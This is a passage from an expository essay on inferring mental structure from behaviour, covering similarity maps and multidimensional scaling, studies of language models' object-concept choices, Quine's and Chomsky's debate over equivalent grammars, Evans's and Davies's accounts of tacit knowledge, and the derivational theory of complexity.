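2. From each squared value, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, add the average of the whole table, and multiply the result by −½. If the dissimilarities are true distances, the new number for items *i* and *j* equals the sum of the products of their coordinates, measured from the centre of the map.
3. Find the axis along which the points spread out most, then the axis at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining spread, and so on. These axes are the eigenvectors of the new table, and the eigenvalues measure the spread along them.
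4. Keep the first two axes for a flat map and discard the others.

Other versions use only the rank order of the dissimilarities. The program starts with an arrangement of points, compares the order of their distances with the order in the data, and moves the points until it can't reduce the mismatch.

Rotating or reflecting a finished map leaves all its distances unchanged, so the data don't determine the map's orientation or give its horizontal axis any special meaning. An investigator who labels that axis "size" needs separate evidence, such as ratings of how large the items are.

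### Four items that do not fit on a plane

Suppose people judge a hammer, a lemon, a cloud and a violin to be equally unlike one another, so that all six pairs have a dissimilarity of 1. Three of the items can go at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The fourth would have to be 1 away from every corner, but the only point on the plane equally far from all three is the centre of the triangle, which is about 0.58 from each. So no flat map can represent these judgements correctly.

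Classical scaling will still produce one. The squared table has 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, so every row, every column and the table as a whole average 0.75. Step 2 gives 0.375 for each item paired with itself and −0.125 for each pair of different items. This table has three axes with an equal spread of 0.5, which means that the items form a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces. A flat map discards a third of the spread, and because the three axes are equal, the data don't determine which third. Two of the possible results are:

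- A triangle with the hammer in the middle. The hammer is 0.58 from each of the others, which are 1 apart, so it looks like the most typical item.
- A square. Four pairs are 0.71 apart and the two diagonal pairs are 1 apart, so the map seems to contain two oppositions, such as hammer against cloud and lemon against violin.

The people who made the judgements drew none of these distinctions.

### Checks on a map

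One check is a misfit score. The best known, which Joseph Kruskal introduced in 1964, is called stress:

stress = √( Σ(*d*ᵢⱼ − *d̂*ᵢⱼ)² / Σ*d*ᵢⱼ² ),

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two items on the map and *d̂*ᵢⱼ is the distance that the data require. In the example all the required distances are equal, and their best common value is the average distance on the map. The stress is then about 0.17 for the square, 0.26 for the triangle and 0 for the tetrahedron. Stress exposes the problem here, but it can also hide it. Many programs that use rank order allow equal dissimilarities to become unequal distances. Under that setting, four equally unlike items impose no condition on the map, and every arrangement gets a perfect score.

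A second check is to try a different form, such as a tree. If four branches of length ½ meet at one point, the items at their ends are all exactly 1 apart along the branches, so a tree fits the judgements perfectly. However, trees cannot fit every set of distances. Four items can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each division gives a sum of the distances within its pairs. In any tree, the two largest of these sums must be equal. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so no tree fits these distances, although a plane does.

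When a tree fits similarity judgements better than a flat map does, we learn something about the judgements, but not that anyone stores a tree. A person who compares lists of features, and finds that no two of four items share any, will also judge them all equally dissimilar, a pattern that a tree can fit exactly and a flat map can't.

Researchers can also hold back some of the judgements and test whether the map predicts them. On the triangular map, the hammer should never be the odd one out, since it is closer to each of the other items than they are to one another. People who find all four items equally different would pick it about a third of the time. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) describes a careful version of this check, using 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects. The method selects the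 number of dimensions by cross-validation on one part of the data and tests the result on another. The predicted similarities are then compared with separate ratings of 48 objects, which guards against a map that works only for odd-one-out choices.

### Judgements that no distance can match

The psychologist Amos Tversky challenged the idea of a map more directly in *Features of Similarity* (1977). On a map, the distance from *a* to *b* equals the distance from *b* to *a*, but he found that similarity judgements can depend on the order. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Across 21 pairs of countries, average similarity ratings were likewise higher when the less prominent country came first.

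Tversky proposed that people compare features instead. In his model, the similarity of *a* to *b* increases with the features they share and decreases with the features that only one of them has:

*s*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(shared) − α*f*(only *a*) − β*f*(only *b*),

where *f* measures the importance of a set of features. Suppose that the shared features count for 4, those of North Korea alone for 1 and those of China alone for 5, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, and that of China to North Korea is 4 − 2.5 − 0.2 = 1.3.

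Analysts who want a map usually average the numbers for the two orders, replacing both with 1.9. The map's symmetry therefore comes from the averaging. Odd-one-out tasks remove the asymmetry before any averaging, because participants who keep two items together don't indicate which is similar to which.

Tversky's evidence refutes the claim that similarity judgements depend on distance alone, but not every theory that places concepts in a space. In 1978 Carol Krumhansl proposed that similarity also depends on how crowded the space is around each item, so a judgement can change with the order in which two items are compared. Tversky's feature theory and Krumhansl's can both produce asymmetric judgements, so we can't tell from the asymmetry whether people store features or positions.

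### The dispute over students' cognitive structure

Educational researchers used the same methods to study what students had learned. Richard Shavelson, an educational psychologist, compared students' associations to physics terms with the way their textbook related those terms. A student who responds to "force" with "mass" and "acceleration", for example, names the two quantities that Newton's second law relates to force. Researchers called the pattern in a student's responses the student's cognitive structure.

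In 1983 the philosopher D. C. Phillips criticised this work in *Educational Psychologist*. He doubted that one can infer cognitive structure from behaviour, and thought that researchers had confused the structure of a student's mind with the structure of the subject matter. He also questioned whether their measurements supported their interpretations.

Shavelson replied that the inference is sound if researchers make it cautiously and adequately constrain the data. He denied the confusion, because he defined cognitive structure as the student's public understanding of how the subject is structured. He also cited earlier research to support his interpretation of word associations.

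This definition makes Shavelson's measurements easier to defend but weakens the conclusion. A student's public understanding is close to what the student says and does, so a map of associations can describe it without revealing anything about internal representations. Phillips's doubt still applies to claims about a state inside the student. For example, a student who has memorised which words appear together in the textbook could produce the same associations as one who can use the law to solve problems. A researcher would have to set both students problems to tell them apart.

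The psychologist James Greeno also replied to Phillips. His own research had relied on richer evidence, the steps that students take as they solve problems, and he had written computer programs to model those steps. Such a program has to account for the order of the steps as well as the answer, so it rules out more alternatives than a map of associations does.

### Maps drawn from the choices of language models

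A language model can do an odd-one-out task too. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices about the same 1,854 objects from each of two models. ChatGPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw photographs. They compared the results with 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people. Each set covers only about 0.44 per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

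The method they used gives each object a list of weights, none of them negative, on a set of dimensions. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, so it is high when both have large weights on the same dimensions. The probability that a participant keeps *i* and *j* together and rejects *k* is

*p* = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / (exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)).

A program adjusts the weights until the formula predicts the observed choices as well as possible, while a penalty pushes as many weights as it can towards zero. Du and colleagues obtained the following results, where guessing would predict 33.3 per cent of the choices:

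| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated maximum, given inconsistent choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Correlation of predicted with measured similarity, 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Dimensions per object needed for 95–99% of full performance | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

The predictions show that the choices have a stable structure, but some features of the description come from the method. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because an earlier analysis had found 66 for people, although predictions had stopped improving at about 60. They also concluded that a few dimensions characterise each object, but the penalty favours that result whatever the choices are.

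The fact that the dimensions are meaningful is better evidence. The researchers could easily label 60 of ChatGPT-3.5's 66 dimensions, with names such as "animal-related" and "food-related". When they applied the method to random representations, the dimensions made no sense, so the method doesn't produce meaningful dimensions from every input.

Of the 66 dimensions, 31 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. People had dimensions for red, white and black that the models lacked. ChatGPT-3.5 may have lacked them because the descriptions it was given covered the general kind of object and not the colours in a particular photograph. Du and colleagues report that more detailed descriptions brought the model's choices closer to people's.

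Participants contributed about 380 choices each on average, so the human map describes a population, and any one person's representation may not have the same 66 dimensions.

Du and colleagues also compared the maps with brain scans of four people who had looked at photographs of natural scenes. By one measure, the map from ChatGPT-3.5 matched the similarities between patterns of brain activity about 60 per cent as well as the human map did, and Gemini's about 85 per cent. This supports the claim that the models' choices follow distinctions that the human brain also responds to, but it is not evidence about the models' activations. Victoria Bela nevertheless reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the researchers had confirmed that language models can spontaneously create a humanlike system for understanding and sorting objects.

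A map can also fit a model's choices very well without being humanlike. *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, a conference abstract, reports that a map fitted GPT-4o's choices better than it fitted people's, and needed only six dimensions. Yet GPT-4o and the participants made the same choice in only 47 per cent of triplets.

### Agreement across tasks

If people draw on one store of concepts in many tasks, maps from different tasks should agree. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, using lists of features, choices of which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, and ratings of how similar pairs of words are. The feature lists came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium, and the other data came from workers in the United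 States.

To compare two maps, the researchers rotated and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measured how much of the variation in distances the maps shared. For people, the maps from features and choices shared 96 per cent of the variation, those from features and ratings 84 per cent, and those from choices and ratings 72 per cent. For GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, the map from ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either of the other two.

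The map built from GPT-3's choices still predicted 78 per cent of the model's held-out choices, compared with 75 per cent for people. Predicting more judgements of the same kind therefore doesn't show that a structure extends to other tasks.

Suresh and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 may have no stable core of concepts, since a language model recalculates its representation of each word from the surrounding text. But most of the disagreement between GPT-3's maps involved the ratings, so it may just have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The maps from its features and choices shared 72 per cent of the variation, as much as the least similar pair of human maps. The high human figures also need some caution, because half of the items were alive and half were not, and any two maps that separate the halves widely will agree on most of the large distances.

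*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's judgements converge when they compare things in vision and in language. This agreement makes it less likely that the structure is a product of one task, but it can't show what form the common source takes, because a shared list of features could produce the same agreement as a shared map.

### Comparing the maps with activations

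With an open model, researchers can compare a map built from its choices with the similarities among its activations. Du and colleagues did this for 48 objects and found a correlation of 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, a model that also accepts images. Qwen2-VL's choices had a correlation of 0.70 with human choices, while its activations had a correlation of only 0.42, so it would have been wrong to infer from the choices that the measured activations were equally humanlike. But these activations came from the part of Qwen2-VL that processes images, and the later parts that produce the answer may match the choices better.

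In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a much larger scale, with eight open models and 5,000 English nouns. In a forced-choice task, a model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. For each noun, 313 trials covered all the others once. In a free-association task, the model produced five words for each noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. The two tasks together took more than 17.5 million trials.

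The researchers calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of nouns, first from the responses and then from the activations in each layer, and correlated the two sets of similarities. The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. They explained the difference by noting that forced choice gathers responses about the same nouns for every cue, while free associations scatter over a large vocabulary and overlap little. The low correlation for free association therefore doesn't show that the models lack a structured representation of the nouns.

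The activations of the other seven models gave a much better prediction, with an average correlation of 0.74. For nouns held out of the analysis, a combination of the other models' activations and two older methods of representing words accounted for 56.9 per cent of the variation in the target model's similarities. Adding the target model's own responses raised this to 58.7 per cent. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that forced choice could in principle be used to study closed models. It does add information about the particular model, but on these figures an outsider would learn more about a closed model from the activations of similar open models.

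How closely the activations matched the forced choices also depended on the layer, and the best layer varied with the text around the noun. When the prompt asked about the noun's meaning or set one of the tasks, the best match was about 30 per cent of the way through the network. When the researchers averaged the noun's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, it was about 72 per cent of the way through. A model therefore has many sets of similarities among its concepts, and a map drawn from its choices may match some of them better than others.

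Schiekiera and colleagues note that even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the activations they measured cause the choices. They propose altering or removing particular activations to see whether the similarities in the model's choices change as predicted.

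## Different grammars for the same sentences

Two different grammars can make exactly the same predictions, whereas two maps of the same similarity judgements usually make at least slightly different ones, so further judgements may fit one map better. In linguistics, a grammar is a finite set of rules that generates the sentences of a language, often infinitely many, and two different sets of rules can provably generate the same sentences. If speakers accept exactly those sentences, we can't tell from their judgements of which sentences are acceptable which set of rules they use, or whether they use either.

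### Weak and strong equivalence

Two grammars are weakly equivalent if they generate the same strings, which are sequences of words or other symbols. They are strongly equivalent if they also give every string the same structure. The structure of a sentence is the way its words group into phrases, which linguists show with brackets or a tree.

Take a language whose only strings are *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on. Two small grammars generate it, where S stands for "sentence" and the arrow means "can be replaced by":

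- The left-branching grammar has the rules S → S *a* and S → *a*.
- The right-branching grammar has the rules S → *a* S and S → *a*.

The left-branching grammar produces *aaa* by rewriting S as S *a*, then as S *a a*, then as *a a a*. The last letter joins a phrase that already contains the first two, so the structure is [[*a a*] *a*]. The right-branching grammar goes through *a* S, *a a* S and *a a a*, and the structure is [*a* [*a a*]]. Both grammars generate exactly the strings of one or more *a*'s, so we can't tell from any string which one produced it. They are weakly but not strongly equivalent. A third grammar, with the rules S → S S and S → *a*, also generates the same strings, but it allows both structures for *aaa* and five for *aaaa*.

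The way a string is grouped can affect its meaning. The expression 9 − 4 − 3 equals 2 if we group it as [9 − 4] − 3, and 8 if we group it as 9 − [4 − 3]. A person who answers 2 therefore gives evidence about grouping that a list of well-formed expressions could not. With plus signs, both groupings give 16, so the answer doesn't distinguish them. Two grammars may therefore be behaviourally equivalent for an observer who records only which strings people accept, but not for one who also records what people take the strings to mean. Even the answer 2 doesn't show that the person built a tree, since keeping a running total from left to right gives the same result.

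### Quine's challenge

Quine distinguished between fitting a rule and being guided by it to question claims about such grammars. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, he imagined two schools in Denmark. One teaches English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the other from a streamlined grammar by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars generate the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's behaviour, but each boy is guided only by the one he learned. Both also fit the behaviour of native English speakers, who never learned either grammar and so are guided by neither.

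Chomsky and his followers claimed that native speakers fall between these two conditions, following one system of rules without being able to state it. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge of the rules, and it supposedly helps cause speech and understanding. If speakers have it, one of two weakly equivalent grammars can be right and the other wrong. Quine asked what evidence could decide between them.

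Suppose that two grammars generate the same sentences, but one divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, while the other divides it into A and BC. Quine pointed out that we can't settle which division is correct just by asking speakers, because we don't understand the question ourselves until we have a test for the correct division. He didn't think that simplicity would help either, because a claim about speakers' minds has content only if the linguist's grammar has manageable rivals. If every rival were hopelessly complicated, the linguist could just choose the simplest grammar that generates the right sentences, and the claim about speakers' minds would add nothing.

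Quine wanted the claim that speakers use one grammar rather than another to make a difference to what they are disposed to do, beyond accepting or rejecting strings. He suggested looking at which transformations or inferences they accept, and linguists use such tests. Speakers who accept "The dog chased the rabbit" also accept "What the dog did was chase the rabbit", which suggests that "chase the rabbit" is a phrase. But they also accept "The dog chased, and the fox caught, the rabbit", where "the dog chased" seems to be a unit. A linguist has to decide which of these tests reveals the structure and which needs some other explanation.

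Another proposal relies on whether speakers recognise the rules of a grammar as their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes an argument Thomas Nagel made in 1969. In psychoanalysis, a patient may come to recognise an unconscious belief as their own. Nagel thought speakers often feel the same recognition when they see an accurate statement of a grammatical rule they have long obeyed, and that this is a reason to say they already knew the rule. Stephen Stich objected that most of the rules linguists propose are too abstract and technical for speakers to recognise in this way. The proposal also fails in the case that worried Quine, where two grammars are equivalent, because a speaker might recognise the rules of both equally well.

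Quine had a similar worry about universal grammar, the features that Chomsky thought all human languages share. A linguist who claims that every language has subjects and predicates may have found them by translating each language into English and labelling whatever corresponds to the English subject and predicate. The finding would then come from the method of translation, much as the INRC group comes from propositional logic.

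### Chomsky's reply

In *Reflections on Language* (1975) and *Rules and Representations* (1980), Chomsky replied that Quine had only described the ordinary underdetermination of theory by evidence, meaning that more than one theory always fits the available data. Physicists can't put instruments inside the sun, so they infer the reactions there from what reaches the earth. Other theories could fit the same observations, but physicists still treat the best theory as a claim about the sun. Chomsky thought linguists were equally entitled to treat the best grammar as a claim about speakers.

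This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there can be no fact about which grammar speakers use just because the sentences they accept don't reveal it. But Martin and Smith (1974) note that Quine thought every kind of theory involves guesswork that goes beyond observation, so he could hardly have supposed that only linguists had to guess. His more specific complaint was that linguists had not explained what it would be for one grammar to guide speakers and an equivalent one not to. Rival theories of the sun, by contrast, involve different reactions, and physicists can look for the particles that each reaction would release.

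Chomsky also pointed to evidence from other languages. If all children are born with the same limits on the grammars they can learn, then a fact about Japanese can count against a proposed grammar of English, because no child could learn a rule that breaks those limits. This meets Quine's demand for evidence beyond the acceptability of English sentences. However, most of the evidence still consists of sentences that people accept, now in several languages, and the linguist prefers the grammar that covers them most economically. To draw a conclusion about speakers, we must also assume that their internal states are organised in the same economical way. That assumption is false of the program that looks up sums in a table, even though the carrying rule describes its answers much more briefly than the table's 8,100 entries do.

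### Gareth Evans's hundred sentences

In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an account of what it takes for one of two equivalent theories, but not the other, to be true of a speaker. His example uses theories of meaning rather than grammars, but it raises the same problem. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains the proposal in detail and criticises it.

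Evans imagined a language with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* applies to bald things, *Fa* means that John is bald. Two theories give the meaning of every sentence correctly:

- The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence.
- The word theory has 21 axioms. Ten say what the names stand for, and ten say what the predicates apply to. The last is a combining axiom, by which a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to the thing its name stands for.

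Evans did not think that speakers believe these axioms. Wright explains why by comparing a person with a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from their family, give it to an enemy or take small doses to build up resistance. What they do depends on what else they believe and want. The rat only avoids the food, so calling its state a belief adds nothing. Tacit knowledge that *a* stands for John is like the rat's state, because it is used only to understand sentences that contain *a*.

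Evans therefore took the axioms to describe dispositions. A speaker tacitly knows that *a* stands for John if and only if they have a disposition that covers every predicate. If they tacitly know what a predicate applies to and hear it joined to *a*, they will judge that the sentence is true if and only if the predicate applies to John. Tacit knowledge of a predicate is defined in the same way, with the roles of name and predicate reversed.

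So far this doesn't favour the word theory, because the list theory predicts the same judgements about all 100 sentences. Evans added that each disposition must come from an underlying state that causes the judgements. For the list theory to be true of a speaker, there must be 100 such states. For the word theory to be true, there must be 20, with two of them involved in understanding each sentence and each involved in understanding ten. This makes a difference that an observer can look for:

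- Learning. Suppose we teach someone the ten sentences with *a* and the ten with *F*, which is 19 in all because *Fa* is in both sets. If the word theory is true of them, they should understand the other 81 without further teaching. If the list theory is true, they should understand only the 19.
- Loss. If the word theory is true, damage to the state for *a* should affect all ten sentences with *a*. If the list theory is true, damage to one state should affect one sentence.

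The evidence from loss could be very strong. If someone lost ten of the 100 sentences at random, the chance of losing exactly the ten that share some word is about one in 870 billion. But this calculation assumes that the 100 states fail independently.

Evans thought that an adequate account of the speaker's brain would settle the matter. Wright considers this a mistake, because we would use evidence from learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept. Wright is partly right, because researchers would need to know what the state for *a* does before they could recognise it in a brain. But once they had found a likely candidate, they could interfere with it and see whether the person lost those ten sentences, which is a different test from waiting for a natural loss.

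### Martin Davies's refinement

Martin Davies developed the proposal in "Tacit knowledge and semantic theory: can a 5% difference matter?" (1987). He required that the causes of a speaker's understanding have the same structure as the theory's derivations. If the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of ten sentences, for example, the speaker must have one state that helps explain how they understand all ten. Philosophers call this requirement the mirror constraint.

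Davies considered a third theory, which has no separate combining axiom. Under its axiom for *F*, *F* joined to any name is true if and only if the thing named is bald. This theory has 20 axioms instead of 21, and it makes the same predictions as the word theory about losing a name or a predicate. To tell this theory from the word theory, Davies used revision, which is how a speaker's understanding changes when they correct a mistake. Suppose speakers learn that they have misunderstood what joining a name to a predicate means, and that *Fa* really means that John was once bald. One correction should change how they understand all 100 sentences if they have a single state for combination, but they should need ten corrections if each predicate has its own way of combining with names.

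| | List theory | Word theory | Word theory without a combining axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms | 100 | 21 | 20 |
| Sentences affected by losing a name | none beyond those lost one by one | 10 | 10 |
| Corrections needed if combination has a different meaning | 100 | 1 | 10 |

Revision also answers a counterexample to the evidence from loss, which *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosopher's blog post, explains. Davies imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a grid of memory cells with ten rows and ten columns. Each cell needs two nutrients, and if a supply fails, a whole row or column loses its contents. This speaker would lose every sentence with *a* at once, as the word theory predicts, even though the list theory is true of them. Davies answered that the supply of nutrients does not depend on what the cells store. If the speaker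 learned that *Fa* is about Harry and not about John, only one cell would change, whereas a speaker with a single state for *a* would change their understanding of all ten sentences containing *a*.

The blog post questions whether this solves the problem, since someone might invent a similar mechanism for revision. Suppose that whenever one cell in a row changes, an updating device rewrites the other nine. To work out what to put in each cell, the device must identify which part of "John is bald" came from the name. The speaker therefore has a mechanism that treats *a* as a separate word, but uses it only to correct mistakes and still understands each sentence by reading one cell. Patterns of revision would then be good evidence that a speaker represents the word *a*, but not that this representation is used in ordinary understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar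 possibility about learning, that rules might help children acquire a language and then fall out of use, like training wheels.

Wright had made several other objections to Evans's account. Evans spoke of 20 states, but the word theory has 21 axioms. Wright argued that the combining axiom adds nothing, because someone with all the dispositions for names and predicates already understands what joining them means. Davies's third theory has 20 axioms, so it fits Evans's dispositions better than the theory Evans wanted to defend. Wright also pointed out that the definitions are circular, because the disposition for a name mentions tacit knowledge of predicates and the disposition for a predicate mentions tacit knowledge of names.

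His main objection was that the evidence never requires a theory about meaning. An investigator could keep the list theory and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence with *a*. This would account for the patterns of learning and loss without linking the state to John. Alexander Miller's chapter *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends the mirror constraint against Wright. According to the blog post, Miller answers that a theory that must give the meanings of sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever terms its axioms use.

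Miller's answer is persuasive for the sentences, which do need meanings, but it is weaker evidence that each state inside the speaker is about something. Revision provides better evidence for that. If a speaker learns that *a* stands for Harry, and all ten sentences change from being about John to being about Harry, the state that changed must carry information about who *a* stands for. A description that mentions only a common brain state would not explain why the ten changes were correct.

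Wright preferred to treat a theory of meaning as a program. To understand how homing pigeons find their way, we might first write a program that would guide a machine home, then ask whether pigeons embody it. The axioms of such a program need not correspond one to one with states of the pigeon's brain. Miller argues that this alternative to the mirror constraint presupposes it. He has a point, because many programs would bring the pigeon home, and saying that it embodies one of them requires some match between the program's steps and the causal processes inside the bird.

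The blog post makes a different objection, that none of this is knowledge. The states have no connection with a speaker's reasons, and the speaker needs no grasp of the concepts in the axioms. That may be a good reason to drop the word "knowledge", but the claim that speakers have one state for each word doesn't depend on calling those states knowledge. Wright also observed that philosophers who built theories of meaning had gathered almost no data on how people acquire or lose a language, although on Evans's account they needed such data. Evans and Davies had described what the evidence would look like without collecting it.

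### The derivational theory of complexity

Psychologists had begun collecting evidence of another kind in the 1960s, by measuring time. Chomsky's grammar of 1957 contained transformations, which are rules that turn one sentence structure into another. One transformation, for example, turned the structure of an active sentence into that of a passive. If people carry out these transformations when they use language, sentences with more of them should take more time or effort. This prediction is the derivational theory of complexity. *derivational theory of complexity*, an undated essay that follows a psychology textbook, gives three examples:

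| Sentence | Transformations | Words |
|---|---|---|
| The robot shoots the ghost. | 0 | 5 |
| The ghost is shot by the robot. | 1 | 7 |
| Is the ghost not shot by the robot? | 3 | 8 |

Sentences with more transformations may also be longer, as the last column shows. They can also differ in meaning; the third, for example, is a negative question. So an experimenter who finds that the third sentence takes longest can't yet attribute the delay to the transformations.

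In *A chronometric study of some relations between sentences* (1964), George Miller and Kathryn McKean asked people to convert one type of sentence into another. The participants controlled how long each sentence stayed in view. Miller and McKean subtracted the time people took when they didn't have to change the sentence, and treated the difference as the time needed for the transformation. Changing between active and passive took more extra time than changing between affirmative and negative. Each change involves one transformation, so counting transformations could not explain the result. The theory had to allow some transformations to take longer than others.

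A more serious difficulty is that Miller and McKean told people to transform sentences. Unsurprisingly, this took time, but the result doesn't show that people transform a passive sentence back into an active one whenever they hear it. The essay mistakenly describes the measurements as the time people took to comprehend sentences. Harris Savin and Ellen Perchonock avoided this problem in 1965 by having people hear a sentence followed by eight unrelated words and then try to recall both. People generally recalled fewer of the words after sentences with more transformations, as if those sentences took up more room in memory.

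The theory began to fail when experimenters tried other transformations. Jerry Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett reviewed the results in *The Psychology of Language* (1974). In the grammars of the time, "John phoned the girl up" had one more transformation than "John phoned up the girl", but people did not find it harder. Linguists derived "the red house" from "the house which is red" in several steps, but the shorter phrase is no harder. Linguists also derived short passives such as "The boy was hit" from full passives by deleting "by someone", and the short passives were no harder than the full ones.

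Dan Slobin found in 1966 that even the difference between actives and passives depended on meaning. It largely disappeared when only one of the two things mentioned could have performed the action. People who read "The flowers are being watered by the girl" don't need the grammar to know who is watering what. If they had to undo the passive transformation before understanding a sentence, the difference should have remained.

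These failures mattered to linguists as well as psychologists. Fortis, in a history of this research, observes that such experiments threatened linguistics' independence because they could disconfirm transformations, the most distinctive part of Chomsky's grammar. Chomsky's theory was also changing. By 1965 he no longer derived negative sentences and questions from simple affirmative statements in the same way, so an experiment designed to count the transformations of 1957 might not test the new grammar.

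In 1978 Joan Bresnan argued that linguists should adopt a grammar with far fewer transformations, partly so that it would fit what psychologists had learned about comprehension. Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg replied in the 1980s that the experiments had tested two assumptions together: that people use a transformational grammar, and that they carry out its steps one after another, each taking a fixed amount of time. If people can carry out several steps at once, a sentence with three transformations might take no longer to understand than a sentence with one. The same grammar would then fit the comprehension times under a different assumption about processing.

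The two grammars for strings of *a*'s require different amounts of memory depending on the processor. Suppose one processor reads from left to right and combines letters as soon as they complete a phrase. With the left-branching grammar, it never holds more than two items in memory. With the right-branching grammar, no phrase is complete until the last letter, so it has to hold all ten letters of a ten-letter string. A second processor starts from S and predicts what will come. It holds only two items with the right-branching grammar, but with the left-branching grammar it has to write out all ten letters before it can check the first. If people remember long strings as easily as short ones, they may be using either the left-branching grammar with the first processor or the right-branching grammar with the second.

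Berwick and Weinberg were therefore right that the failures did not refute transformational grammar, but their reply also implies that the early successes do not confirm it. If we can choose our assumptions about the processor after seeing the times, different grammars can fit the same results. This is one case of the general problem that different internal processes can predict the same data. To learn anything about the grammar, we need separate evidence about how the processor works. Priming experiments test for signs of structure without relying on a count of steps, by measuring whether hearing a structure makes people more likely to use it again.

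### Michael Devitt's objection

The philosopher Michael Devitt drew a more radical conclusion in *Ignorance of Language* (2006). He argued that a grammar is a theory of the sentences that speakers produce and understand, not of their minds.

Devitt draws a comparison with the honeybee's dance. A bee returning from a source of food dances in a way that indicates the food's direction and distance. Biologists have worked out the rules that relate the movements to the location, but these rules don't establish how the bee produces the right movements, and they need not be represented inside it. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves are legal but don't describe how players think.

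Devitt accepts that a grammar constrains theories of the mind to some extent. Speakers must have some capacity that produces sentences that obey its rules, so a psychologist can reject any account on which they would produce the wrong ones. Devitt says this capacity must "respect" the rules, but it need not represent them or carry out steps that correspond to them. He allows that speakers might represent the rules, though he thinks this hypothesis requires its own evidence and that the evidence so far is weak.

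Devitt shares Quine's doubts about the inference from grammar to mind but, unlike Quine, thinks that sentences really have structures, so one of two weakly equivalent grammars can be wrong. "Old men and women" can mean old people of both sexes, or old men together with women of any age. A grammar that gave the phrase only one structure would misdescribe English even if it generated all the right strings. We can therefore have reasons to distinguish two grammars that are not strongly equivalent without claiming that either is in anyone's head.

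Several philosophers and linguists, including Georges Rey and John Collins, have replied that sentences don't have these properties independently of minds. "John is eager to please" and "John is easy to please" have the same sequence of parts of speech, but in the first John does the pleasing, and in the second someone else pleases him. Nothing in the sound marks this difference. The critics conclude that speakers' minds supply the structure, so a theory of the structure has to be a theory of those minds.

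Devitt answers that something can have a property because of people's minds without the property being in their minds. A coin has its value only because people treat it as money, but an economist who studies prices is not studying their minds. This defends the idea that grammars can describe sentences, but it may not keep the study of language as separate from psychology as he wants. If John's role in the two sentences depends on how speakers understand them, speakers must have some internal difference between "eager" and "easy" that leads them to understand the sentences differently. A grammar can guide the search for such differences.

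Another reply appeals to what linguists do. Chomsky and his followers choose between grammars partly by asking which ones children could learn, which would be strange if they only wanted to describe sentences. Devitt can answer that scientists may be mistaken about what their theories describe, and that intending to describe minds doesn't make a description of sentences a description of minds. But linguists who use facts about learning as evidence are no longer relying on the sentences alone. When a speaker understands the 81 untaught sentences of Evans's language, that is some evidence that the speaker has separate states for separate words. The rules of the honeybee's dance, worked out from the movements alone, provide no comparable evidence about the bee's internal organisation. However, the speaker's separate states could produce the right understanding without containing any statement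 of the combining axiom.

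## Different processes that predict the same behaviour

Psychologists call it mimicry when models with different internal processes predict the same data. Those who studied imagery and memory in the 1970s ran into this problem, as had those who tried to infer grammars from comprehension times. Two well-known cases are the dispute over mental images and the question of whether people process several items one after another or all at once.

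### Pictures and propositions

When people try to remember how many windows their house has, they often report picturing the house and counting. Imagery theorists such as Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn held that the mind stores visual information in a spatial form, separate from the form it uses for words. Their opponents thought that the mind stores both kinds of information as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. For example, "The cat is on the chair" and its French translation express the same proposition.

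John Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, reviewed the evidence and found that each side of the debate over mental imagery could explain the other's evidence. For example, critics of imagery had pointed out that people who forget part of an image tend to lose a meaningful part rather than an arbitrary piece. This seems to count against pictures in the head, since tearing a corner off a photograph removes whatever was there. But Anderson described a memory that stores a scene as several small overlapping pictures, each showing a meaningful part and linked to verbal labels. Losing one of those pictures would also mean forgetting a meaningful part.

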